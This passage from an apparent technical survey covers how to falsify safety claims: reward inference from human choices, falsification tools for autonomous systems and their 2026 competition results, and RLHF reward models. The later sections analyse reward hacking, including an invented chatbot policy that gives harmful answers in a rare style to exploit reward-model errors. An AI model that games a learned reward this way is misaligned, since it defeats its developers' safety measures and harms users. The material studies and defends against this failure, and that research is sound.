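The limit can be hard to meet in practice. For the passenger's question about the two trips, with c = 1, κ is about 0.94, and failures begin 0.143 away from the learned weight. The theorem rules out an error of that size only if the divergence is below about 0.01. That is roughly the gap between a model that predicts a 50% chance of some answer and a person who gives it 57% of the time.

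Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the log-probability of going up has two peaks. They warn that someone who relies on the theorem where it doesn't apply could unknowingly make a catastrophic inference. Their limits on the divergence for particular biases can also be extremely loose. For people who misjudge how their actions affect the world, the limit is the size of the misjudgement times a constant, which is at least 75,000 in the paper's grid worlds.

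The experiments therefore give more reason for optimism than the theorem. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control, or who were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In all these cases, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model matched the person's behaviour more closely, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward. But each experiment had only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers assumed that enough data would identify it. If the reward had many weights, a small bias could distort it in more ways.

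Another reply is to assume less about people. This lowers the risk of excluding the true reward, but it leaves more rewards plausible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person can follow the usual rule exactly only if she knows the value of every action. The paper also examines a weaker assumption, that a person who is still learning makes few serious mistakes in the long run. Under this assumption, her choices don't generally reveal her full preferences, because they need not show how she ranks the options she rejects.

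A tester can also let the choice rule vary, such as by allowing any reliability c between 1 and 10, or any planning horizon above three steps. A counterexample then consists of a reward and a choice rule that together fit the evidence. But the tester can't allow every choice rule, because the triviality problem would return. A person with reward r who tends to choose the better option gives the same answers as a person with reward −r who tends to choose the worse one, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, even though the best policy under r is the worst under −r. The tester therefore has to assume something about how people choose that the data can't establish, and a safety claim should state that assumption along with the plausible set.

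## How falsifiers search in autonomous systems

After testers decide which reward functions are plausible, they need a program that searches for one under which the safety claim fails. Most such programs come from engineers who test cars, aircraft and medical devices in simulation, and who mainly study the physical world rather than people's preferences. At each time step, the falsifier chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error, a gust of wind or another driver's braking, and the simulator computes what happens next. The disturbances over a whole run form a trajectory x. Reward weights can be added to x as extra unknowns, but the methods are easier to follow without them.

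### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the probability of failure

In the notation of Corso and colleagues, falsifying a requirement takes only one disturbance x that makes the system violate it, written f(x) ∉ ψ. Finding the most likely failure means finding the x with the highest probability p(x) among those that fail, where p(x) is how often the disturbance occurs in real operation. Engineers get p(x) from data or expert judgement. Estimating the probability of failure means adding up p(x) over every x that fails.

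An invented example shows how the answers differ. A delivery robot must always stay more than 2 m away from pedestrians, and the pedestrian it meets does one of four things:

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Probability | Closest distance to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the kerb | 90% | 4.1 m |
| Crosses at walking pace | 7% | 2.4 m |
| Steps out and stops | 2% | 1.6 m |
| Runs across | 1% | 0.9 m |

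Either of the last two behaviours falsifies the requirement. The overall probability of failure is 3%, and the most likely failure is the pedestrian who steps out and stops. A search for the smallest distance would instead return the running pedestrian, who comes closer but is half as likely.

If a tester keeps only the failures and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the result is the failure distribution. In this example, stepping out has probability 2/3 and running has probability 1/3. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that constructing this distribution solves all these problems, since it contains failures and shows which is most likely.

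### Turning a requirement into a number

Running random simulations until one fails works well if failures are common. If they are rare, the falsifier needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. Engineers get this measure by writing the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and computing a robustness value for each run.

If the requirement is "always stay more than 2 m away" and the distances in a run are 5, 3.5, 2.4 and 3 m, the margins are 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 1 m. For "always", the robustness value is the smallest margin, here 0.4 m. The falsifier changes the disturbances to push this value below zero, which means the robot has come too close.

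Other words have similar rules. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For example, the earlier rule requires two planes to be 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 120 feet apart vertically, the margins are −50 and 20. Because the rule uses "or", its value at that moment is the larger margin, 20.

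Trouble starts when a requirement mixes quantities with different scales. One requirement for a car's automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4. Its robustness value is the larger of

(highest engine speed − 3,000) and (35 − highest road speed in the first 4 seconds)

Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 30. The margins are 400 and 5, so the value is 400. If the car reaches 34 instead, the value is still 400, even though the car nearly broke the speed limit. The falsifier can reduce the value only by lowering the engine speed, which tends to slow the car down. Dividing each signal by its range would help, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. The tool ForeSee instead uses a separate search to choose which part of the requirement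 to work on.

### Global optimisation

An optimiser treats a run as a function that turns a list of numbers into a robustness value. It only needs to run the simulator and read the result, so it works even if the simulator's internal state is inaccessible.

Simulated annealing, one of the oldest methods, makes a random change to x and keeps the change if the value falls. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where a larger β makes the search less random. With β = 2 and Δ = 0.5, that probability is about 37%. Accepting some changes for the worse lets the search leave a local minimum where the value is still above zero.

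The cross-entropy method searches in batches. It might draw 100 disturbance trajectories from a probability distribution, keep the 10 with the lowest robustness values, fit a new distribution to those 10 and draw again. This requires a graded value, because if the simulator outputs only "failed" or "did not fail", the trajectories in a batch without failures can't be ranked.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a fast statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. For every untested x, the model gives a predicted robustness value and an uncertainty. The optimiser next tests the x with the lowest score, which is the prediction minus some multiple of the uncertainty. Suppose one candidate has a predicted value of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 1.2 and 0.5. With a multiple of 2, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so the optimiser tests the second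 candidate, even though its predicted value is safer. The method slows as tests accumulate, because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests.

All optimisers have difficulty with long runs, because longer runs have more inputs to choose. In one benchmark, a falsifier controls the first of five cars for 100 seconds and can change its throttle and brake every 5 seconds. It must therefore choose 40 numbers, or 80 for a run twice as long.

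*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of the ARCH falsification competition, which show simulated annealing performing both very well and very badly. Each tool attempts each requirement in ten runs of at most 1,500 simulations, and the organisers publish results for random search as a comparison. One model is a pacemaker that must deliver 8 to 15 pulses in 10 seconds. With inputs in a fixed format, random search found a violation in six of the ten runs, after an average of 576 simulations. ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, found one in all ten, after an average of 130.

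ATheNA minimises a blend of the robustness value and a hint that engineers write after studying the model, so part of the credit for its results belongs to the engineers. For the pacemaker, the hint was to keep the rate setting low. Even a good hint is not always enough. When the goal was to make a car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds, the hint favoured full throttle and no brake, but ATheNA failed in all ten runs.

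### Path planning

Planning methods build a failing run piece by piece. They need access to the state of the simulated world at every step, and a way to return to an earlier state, either by restarting the simulator from a saved copy or by replaying the run up to that point.

The best-known method, the rapidly exploring random tree, starts with a single state and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state.
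2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to it.
3. Look for a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target, and simulate it.
4. Add the resulting state to the tree as a new branch.

A tree search ends when a branch reaches a failure. An optimiser has to simulate a whole run again to change its last second, whereas a tree search reuses everything before that second. The tree also shows which parts of the state space the search has not covered.

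The method wastes effort if the system can reach only a few of the states the method targets. A car can't turn around within half a second, so when a target would require this, the method keeps choosing the same branches at the edge of what the car can reach, which don't grow. Corso and colleagues describe remedies, such as penalising branches that have repeatedly failed to grow. Simulators with their own randomness are harder to handle, because replaying the same disturbances may lead to a different state. Long runs can also require enormous trees.

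A variant by Koschi and colleagues searches backwards from a failure state for earlier states and disturbances that lead to it. According to Corso and colleagues, this found rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system better than the ordinary forward search, but it needed more computation and a simulator that can start from any observed state. Las Vegas tree search tries long, extreme disturbances before short, moderate ones, since systems tend to fail at the extremes.

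ForeSee also uses a planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, but its tree is made of the parts of the requirement, not the states of the car. It runs an ordinary optimiser at the end of each branch. In the 2026 competition, it made the car exceed the 120 speed limit in eight of ten runs, after an average of 473 simulations.

### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

A falsifier can also be a learned policy. It observes the current state, chooses the next disturbance and receives a reward for causing failures. The simulator only has to reset and step forward, and it can be random because reinforcement learning can handle random outcomes.

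Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to find the most likely failure. At each step the adversary's reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance xₜ in the current state sₜ. It gets no extra reward when the system fails, and it loses λ if the run ends without a failure. (Corso and colleagues present these terms as costs to be minimised, but the logarithm has the sign of a reward.) Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total reward of all failing runs.

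Suppose an adversary controls a pedestrian for three steps. Its score is the sum of the log probabilities of those steps, minus a penalty λ if the run ends without a failure. One failing run has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05 and give a score of −3.0. Another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.0081 and give −4.8. The adversary should therefore prefer the run that is mildly unusual throughout to the one that is normal except for one very unlikely step. A harmless run with probabilities of 0.9 throughout scores −0.3 − λ. With λ = 1, this beats both failures, so the adversary learns to behave harmlessly. The penalty has to exceed about 2.7 for the more likely failure to outscore the harmless run.

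Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many simulations and that its training procedures can be complex and brittle. The 2026 competition gives some reason to doubt the warning about simulations. A new tool, CRLFal, trains a neural network to choose inputs that cause any failure, however unlikely those inputs are. After every step, it calculates how much the system's current behaviour is contributing to a violation, so the network gets feedback long before the simulation ends. With a budget of 100 simulations, CRLFal found a violation of the 120 speed limit in all ten runs, after an average of 31 simulations. Random search never found one with 1,500.

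This is impressive for a method with a reputation for waste. But Khandait and colleagues mention that some tools need tuning for each experiment, which can take a long time, and the simulation counts don't include that work.

### Importance sampling and Bayesian safety validation

To estimate the probability of failure, importance sampling draws from a distribution q that makes failures more likely and counts each sampled failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The ideal q is the failure distribution. In the pedestrian example, stepping out would have probability 2/3 under this q, and each such sample would count as 0.02 ÷ (2/3) = 0.03. Running would have probability 1/3 and count as 0.01 ÷ (1/3), which is also 0.03, so a single sample would give the right answer. But constructing this distribution requires knowing all the failures and their total probability, which is the quantity being estimated.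 Practical methods approximate it using the failures they have found so far, so they have the same weaknesses as the search that finds the failures.

Bayesian safety validation, a method from Moss and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process to predict the probability of failure at every point in the space of test conditions. The only result it needs from each simulation is whether the system failed. Each round runs three tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one at a random point where failure is predicted. The search favors conditions that are common in operation, but less strongly in later rounds, so that it eventually covers the rest.

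In 2023, Moss and colleagues reported applying a search method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images, and the search varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, where ordinary sampling would have found about six. The researchers estimated that the network would fail 0.58% of the time in operation. They said the work was supplementing the certification of a cargo aircraft by the US aviation regulator.

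The estimate comes from the Gaussian process, which classifies a grid of 250,000 points, so it leaves out any failure region the search missed. Nobody knows the network's true failure probability. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances, which Moss and colleagues say should come from flight data. A fine grid is easy to compute with two unknowns but would be impossible with ten.

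Where the true probability is known, the method does very well, and one experiment shows why it needs all three kinds of test. The system had two separate square failure regions, and each version of the method had 90 tests:

| How the method chose its tests | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain points only | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted edges only | 41% | 94% |
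| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The version that found the most failures gave a poor estimate, presumably because it kept returning to regions it had already searched. A high failure count is therefore evidence of good falsification but not of good estimation.

When the system itself behaves randomly, Moss and colleagues weight the observed failures directly, as in ordinary importance sampling. They tested this on a simulated agent that has to work out where it is and then stop near a target. Rarely, the agent fails by never stopping. Sampling starting positions from their real distribution produced this failure in 0.041% of runs, while Moss and colleagues' method produced it in about 9%.

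### The state of the tools in 2026

Eight tools entered the 2026 competition, one more than in 2025. CRLFal and GLLMPro were new, and FReaK did not return. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded for some of these tools when the input had a fixed format, with the average number of simulations in the successful runs in brackets. The last two rows use the benchmark with five cars in a line, in which the four following cars obey a fixed driving rule.

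| Requirement | Random search | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| The last two cars regularly stay at least 8 apart for 5 s | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | no result |
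| A wide gap between the first two cars soon reaches the last two | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

Most of the benchmark is easy, since random search succeeded in all ten runs on 15 of the 24 requirements outside a synthetic set. Random search also sometimes beat sophisticated tools. On the engine requirement in the second row, ConBO-LS, which uses Bayesian optimisation, succeeded in six runs, and ARIsTEO, which searches a faster approximation of the simulator, succeeded in four. The comparison is a little unfair to ConBO-LS, because that tool spreads one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a model. Khandait and colleagues are right not to name a winner, because CRLFal had a smaller budget than the others and ATheNA had hints.

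GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness values of earlier attempts. In every run, the first input it proposed broke the speed limit. Random search had found no failure in 15,000 simulations, so with 95% confidence, less than about 0.02% of random inputs break the limit. But anyone who reads the input names "throttle" and "brake" can guess how to break it. Failures can therefore be extremely rare among random inputs but quite common among real drivers, so estimates of failure probability depend heavily on the choice of p(x).

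When the names suggest no obvious answer, GLLMPro can do worse than random search, as in the last row. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. But the team used a model from August 2025 with low reasoning effort, and newer models may well do better.

Two requirements were not falsified by any tool in 2026. The first is that the pressure in a steam condenser stays between 87 and 87.5 for the last 5 seconds of a 35-second simulation. This requirement is known to be false, because Khandait and colleagues reported that FReaK falsified it in all ten runs in the 2025 competition, after an average of 45 simulations, when it could choose the shape of the input freely. FReaK fits a simplified model of the system, computes the states the model can reach, and picks the least robust trajectory among them. The second is SB2, a synthetic requirement that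 a signal either is above 90 or drops below 50 within 6 seconds. No tool falsified it in 2025 either, but it may still be false.

Some reported successes also failed the organisers' check. In all ten runs with free inputs, a tool called FalCAuN reported breaking the requirement that the last two cars regularly stay 8 apart, but the organisers couldn't confirm this. FalCAuN samples the signals only at certain moments, so it can miss what happens in between.

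Part-X's upper bounds on the share of inputs that fail are the least reliable numbers. For the same requirement about the last two cars, Part-X found no failures and gave a 95% upper bound of zero, while CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight runs. For a requirement about second gear, random search needed 74 simulations on average, which implies that roughly 1% of inputs fail. Part-X again gave an upper bound of zero, even though every one of its runs had found failures. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these bounds in depth. Until someone explains the discrepancies, a developer shouldn't rely on such a bound in a safety case.

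### Adding preferences to the search

To search over preferences as well, the tester adds the reward weights w to the disturbances x. Unlike sensor noise, the weights stay fixed throughout a run. Planning methods can handle fixed parameters. Corso and colleagues describe one that grows a separate tree for each parameter value, drops trees that have stopped growing and starts new ones. An optimiser that searches over 40 numbers can include five weights by searching over 45 instead.

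The likelihood of a disturbance has no direct equivalent for a reward, so the plausibility of the reward takes its place. If D is the evidence about the person, the falsifier could minimise

robustness value − λ × (log p(x) + log P(w | D))

where λ sets how much a bad outcome counts against an unlikely one. Alternatively, the tester can restrict w to the plausible set and leave out its term.

When the person is an agent, such as the driver in the next lane, the tester must also remove her actions from x, because they now follow from w. If the falsifier could still choose her actions freely, the limits on her preferences would have no effect. This leaves the starting positions, the sensor errors and perhaps her random slips in x.

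When the person is a judge, the margin is the largest acceptable loss minus the actual loss. In the two-weight example, with w1 between 1/3 and 1, this is

0.5 − (3 − 7·w1) = 7·w1 − 2.5

Minimising the margin selects a reward near w1 = 1/3, the lower end of the interval. But under the Bradley-Terry rule, the passenger's answer makes higher values of w1 more plausible, at least if all values were equally plausible before. The most plausible falsifying reward therefore lies just below w1 = 5/14, where failures begin. Both rewards are valid counterexamples, but the one near 1/3 describes the most dissatisfied passenger, while the one near 5/14 describes the dissatisfied passenger the developers are most likely to encounter.

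Most of the computation goes into finding the best rival policy, a step that ordinary disturbances don't require. The tested policy needs only one simulation per situation, because its feature totals give its return under any judge's weights w. But the best rival changes with the weights, and finding it means solving a planning problem or training a new policy for each w. A faster option is to keep a list of rival policies with their feature totals and compare the tested policy with the best of them. Any failure found this way is real, but the search will miss failures for which the list contains no good rival.

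For an agent, the falsifier has to work out the person's behaviour again for every new w. Suppose a simulation takes one second. Then 1,500 trials take 25 minutes, but if finding the person's best response takes 200 simulated attempts, the same search needs 300,000 simulations, or about three and a half days. The car keeps its old model of the person throughout, but it has to react to what she does. If it replans 20 times per run, at a quarter of a second each time, the total rises to about three weeks.

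Stopping the inner search early saves time but causes false alarms. The simulated driver may crash only because the search did not find a better action that a person with the same weights would have taken. A tester should therefore recompute the driver's response carefully before accepting a counterexample.

A person's choices can also switch abruptly, which deprives the falsifier of guidance. In the earlier lane-change example, the driver brakes if w1 is below 0.6 and holds her speed if it is above. The robustness value is the same at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, so nothing indicates which way to go. The tester can use a different number, which is how much the driver prefers braking to holding her speed:

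(4·w1 − 1) − (9·w1 − 4) = 3 − 5·w1

This gap is 0.5 at w1 = 0.5 and 0.25 at w1 = 0.55, and it reaches zero at w1 = 0.6, where her behaviour changes. The driving study by Sadigh and colleagues uses a similar gap, the learned reward that a driver would give up by acting differently, so it avoids searching over rewards.

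## Safety claims that rest on a learned reward model

The falsifiers described so far vary a few reward weights on features an engineer chose. For a language model trained on human comparisons, the reward function is a large neural network with no such list of features. It is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number.

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r to their answers with the Bradley-Terry rule. They then train the language model to maximise

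average of r(prompt, response) − β × (divergence from the original model)

The second term keeps the language model close to where it started, and β sets the term's strength. The language model is the policy, a prompt is a state, and a whole response is a single action.

To claim that the result is safe, developers also need a measure of harm, which they often learn from comparisons too. A proof that the learned harm score stays below a limit then shows only that one network behaves well by the standard of another. The proof can be correct even if people would find the responses harmful. So it matters whether a proof concerns the training loss (the quantity developers minimise when they fit the reward model), the fitted model's scores, or the final policy's behaviour. For a proof about the policy, it also matters whether that behaviour is measured by the true reward or a learned one.

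### Low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper that co-author Lukas summarises on the forum LessWrong, proves that a policy can be bad even if it scores well on a reward model that is accurate on held-out data. The model's accuracy is a natural argument for safety, but it doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring policy is good.

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of states and actions in the training data. The average error of R̂ is

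average over D of |R̂ − R| / (highest R − lowest R)

The regret of a policy is its policy loss under R, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible policies, so it runs from 0 to 1. Lukas and his co-authors call D safe if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most ε has a regret below L.

This definition fixes the true reward and varies the learned one, whereas a falsifier starts from the learned reward and looks for a different true one. Both depend on a pair of rewards that agree on the data and favour opposite behaviour elsewhere. Here is such a pair, with invented numbers, for a chatbot that receives a single harmful request:

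| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in ordinary text | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is wrong only about the last response, so its average error is 0.001 × 1.1, or about 0.1% of the range. But the policy that maximises it always gives the harmful answer with emojis, and its regret is 1, the worst possible. (The emojis are from Lukas, who uses them to stand for any style of answer that is rare in the data.)

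Part of the theory is reassuring. If D gives every action in every state some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make D safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in D) × L

With a single prompt, the formula reduces to the smallest probability times L/√2. In the example, with L = 1, that is about 0.0007. The true threshold is 0.001, which is consistent with the paper's proof that the formula is tight up to a factor of √2. The problem is that a language model can write so many different responses that some have almost no chance of appearing in the data, so the smallest probability is almost zero and so is the permitted error.

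In practice, developers stop training at some fixed ε. The paper proves that D is then unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its actions together make up less than ε of the data. In the proof, R̂ equals R everywhere except on this policy's actions, where it is slightly higher than the highest true reward. The policy therefore gets the maximum reward under R̂ at every step, which makes it optimal for R̂. The error on its actions is at most slightly more than the range of R, and these actions are rare enough in the data that the average error stays below ε.

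More data of the right kind doesn't always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share an action, every possible D is unsafe, because their shares of the data sum to at most 1 and so at least one policy gets ε or less. With ε = 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough.

The penalty for drifting from the original model does not always prevent this. A proven version of the result covers the full procedure, including human comparisons and the penalty. If the original model gives every response some probability, and each prompt has at least one bad response that is sufficiently improbable, then data sampled from that model is unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts.

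The penalty is weak here because the error needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose β = 0.1 and all responses score the same except one, whose original probability is one in a million. That response needs a score only 1.84 higher than the others to end up with 99% of the probability. A response a thousand times rarer needs a score 2.53 higher, but the average weights errors by original probability, so an error on that response counts a thousandth as much.

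The theorem covers the worst case. A single bad reward model makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it, and the analysis treats both training steps as black boxes. Deep learning often does better than its worst case. Lukas's paper presents the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and as a potential explanation for jailbreaks, but leaves open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this source. The paper also derives a set of linear inequalities that test exactly whether D is safe when there is no penalty. Computing them requires the true reward, so the test is useful only in toy problems.

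The theorem therefore refutes an argument for safety and not any particular policy. It also suggests what to measure instead. Under R̂ the trained policy is at least as good as the truly best one, so its loss under R satisfies

loss ≤ (how much R̂ underrates the best policy) + (how much R̂ overrates the trained policy)

In the example, this gives 0 + 1.1, and the true loss is 1. The second term depends on what the trained policy does, so a developer can estimate it by asking people to judge the policy's responses. A few dozen responses would reveal the emoji answers, which make up one response in a thousand in the original data but all of the trained policy's output. This check would still miss prompts that are rare in use.

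### Sampling many reward models

Five years earlier, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) had looked for policies of this kind, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They replaced the single reward model with a large sample of reward models that fit the same comparisons, and checked how a policy scored across the sample.

The value-at-risk method for demonstrations does this in small grid worlds, but it must solve a planning problem for every reward it tries, which takes more than ten hours each time in an Atari game. The newer method, Bayesian REX, avoids planning by using rankings of whole demonstrations. It first trains a neural network to summarise each game frame in 64 numbers, using the rankings and a few auxiliary tasks such as predicting the next frame. It then freezes the network and treats a frame's reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.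 Bayesian REX totals these numbers once for each demonstration, after which testing a new set of weights against the rankings takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes. One more multiplication, of these weights by a policy's average totals for the 64 numbers, gives the policy's return under every set.

For each policy, Brown and colleagues report the average return over the sampled rewards and the 5th percentile, which the policy's return exceeds under 95% of those rewards. The "partly trained" policy in the table is the best of four that they saved at different stages of training on the real game score.

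| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In both games, better demonstrations tended to last longer, so many of the sampled reward functions give a small positive reward for every frame survived. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, and it has the highest average predicted return. The problem is visible in its 5th-percentile return, which is low because some reward functions that fit the rankings equally well give a slightly negative reward for each of those frames.

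A low 5th percentile does not show that a policy is bad. In Breakout, the policy with by far the worst 5th percentile plays best. The demonstrations scored at most 32, so they did not rule out a person who wants only the lower bricks hit. Brown and colleagues then added one run of this policy to the rankings as better than all the demonstrations, and one run of doing nothing as worse. The 5th percentile became 289.1 for the good policy and −13.5 for doing nothing. The two added runs ruled out the falsifying rewards for the good policy, which had been consistent with the earlier evidence.

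The method also reports returns rather than losses, so a low percentile may only mean that some of the sampled reward functions give every policy a low return. In the racing game Enduro, even the good human demonstration has a 5th-percentile return of −113.2, compared with −214.3 for a demonstrator who rammed other cars.

All 100,000 rewards use the same 64 numbers per frame, so they all miss anything the frozen network has discarded.

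Researchers have extended this idea to language models and found the same limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and had the policy maximise a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest, which reduced the exploitation of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit a misleading feature if all the models reward it. Another method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model and trains the policy to maximise a pessimistic score. These methods use alternative rewards during training, whereas Bayesian REX used them to examine finished policies.

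### A high-confidence limit on learned harm

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that their algorithm returns an unsafe language model with probability at most δ, which the user chooses.

The algorithm learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, each from its own comparisons. It trains a candidate policy to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit τ. Then it takes prompts that it has held back, scores the candidate's responses with the cost model, and computes

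upper bound = mean cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound exceeds τ, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" in place of a policy. For example, with 4,000 responses, δ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 4, the second term is 0.08. With τ = 0, a candidate with a mean cost of −0.10 passes, and one with −0.05 fails.

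Unlike most such proofs, this one concerns the final policy. It uses fresh prompts and doesn't depend on how the training went. But the theorem defines "unsafe" as having an average score above τ from the learned cost model, not in terms of true harm.

For this cost model, we can construct a falsifying cost function without searching. Adding 3 to every cost changes none of the comparisons that the Bradley-Terry rule predicts, so the shifted model fits people's answers as well as the learned one. But a policy with a mean cost of −2 under the learned model has a mean cost of 1 under the shifted model, so it meets a limit of 0 under the first and breaks it under the second. Because people only compare two responses to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. The constant that training produces depends on how the network was initialized, not on people's answers.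 An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added terms to the training loss that push the costs of harmful and harmless responses apart. Chittepu and colleagues omitted these terms and used the standard Bradley-Terry rule.

There are two ways to fix this. One is to limit the difference between the policy's cost and a reference model's cost on the same prompts, since the constants then cancel. The other is to ask people whether a response is acceptable, as well as which of two is worse. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does the second. It uses absolute judgments of harmlessness to estimate how far a policy is from each safety limit, and claims high-probability safety for every policy run during training. These judgments provide the zero point that comparisons lack, but the safety claim still depends on the judgments being right.

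Other limits would remain even with a perfect cost model. The guarantee covers an average, so one response with a cost of 50 is acceptable if fifty others have a cost of −1. It holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people who try to evade detection will change the mix. The probability δ also limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy, not what share of the returned policies are unsafe. If a developer's training always produces candidates slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them may pass a test with δ = 0.1. Every policy that passes is then unsafe, although the theorem holds, and a developer who retrains until a candidate passes will eventually get an unsafe policy.

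To test the guarantee, the researchers ran the algorithm 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All 30 policies passed the safety test, and all were safe by the learned cost on a large held-out set. If the trials are independent, this puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which barely supports the claimed 10%. None of the policies was unsafe by this measure, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. GPT-4o mini also compared responses from a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts, and judged the new method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times. This is some outside evidence of safety, but the judge is another language model, and being less harmful than another method doesn't show that a limit holds.

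Refuting the theorem as stated would require running the algorithm many times and finding that more than a fraction δ of the runs return a policy whose average learned cost exceeds the limit τ. One could refute the claim that the policy is safe by finding a cost function that fits people's answers and puts the average cost above that limit, or by having people judge a fresh sample of responses and finding too much harm.

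### Preferences with safety justifications

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people for the missing absolute judgments, but use them to train the reward model rather than to test a policy. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person first drives a car in a learned simulator of a racing game, then watches pairs of short clips and marks each clip as safe or unsafe. Driving on the grass counts as unsafe. If both clips are safe, the person also picks the better one.

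The label for a pair of clips is the probability that the reward model should assign to the first being preferred. It is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if the two are equally good or both unsafe. The developers fit the reward model to these labels. The car then simulates many random sequences of actions and starts carrying out the one with the highest predicted reward.

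According to their Theorem 1, reward models learned this way "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The proof is based on the training loss, which corrects a predicted probability p towards the label μ with strength |p − μ|. When the model favours neither option (p = 0.5), a safety label of 1 gives a correction of 0.5, twice the 0.25 from an ordinary label of 0.75.

This is correct, but only for one moment in training. It leaves out how many answers of each kind there are, and the pull disappears once the model fits the label. It is only an assertion that a stronger pull leads to a reward model that puts safety first, and that such a reward model leads to safe driving. Pairs in which both clips are unsafe don't get the stronger pull, because their label is 0.5. The model learns from them that touching the grass once is as bad as staying on it.

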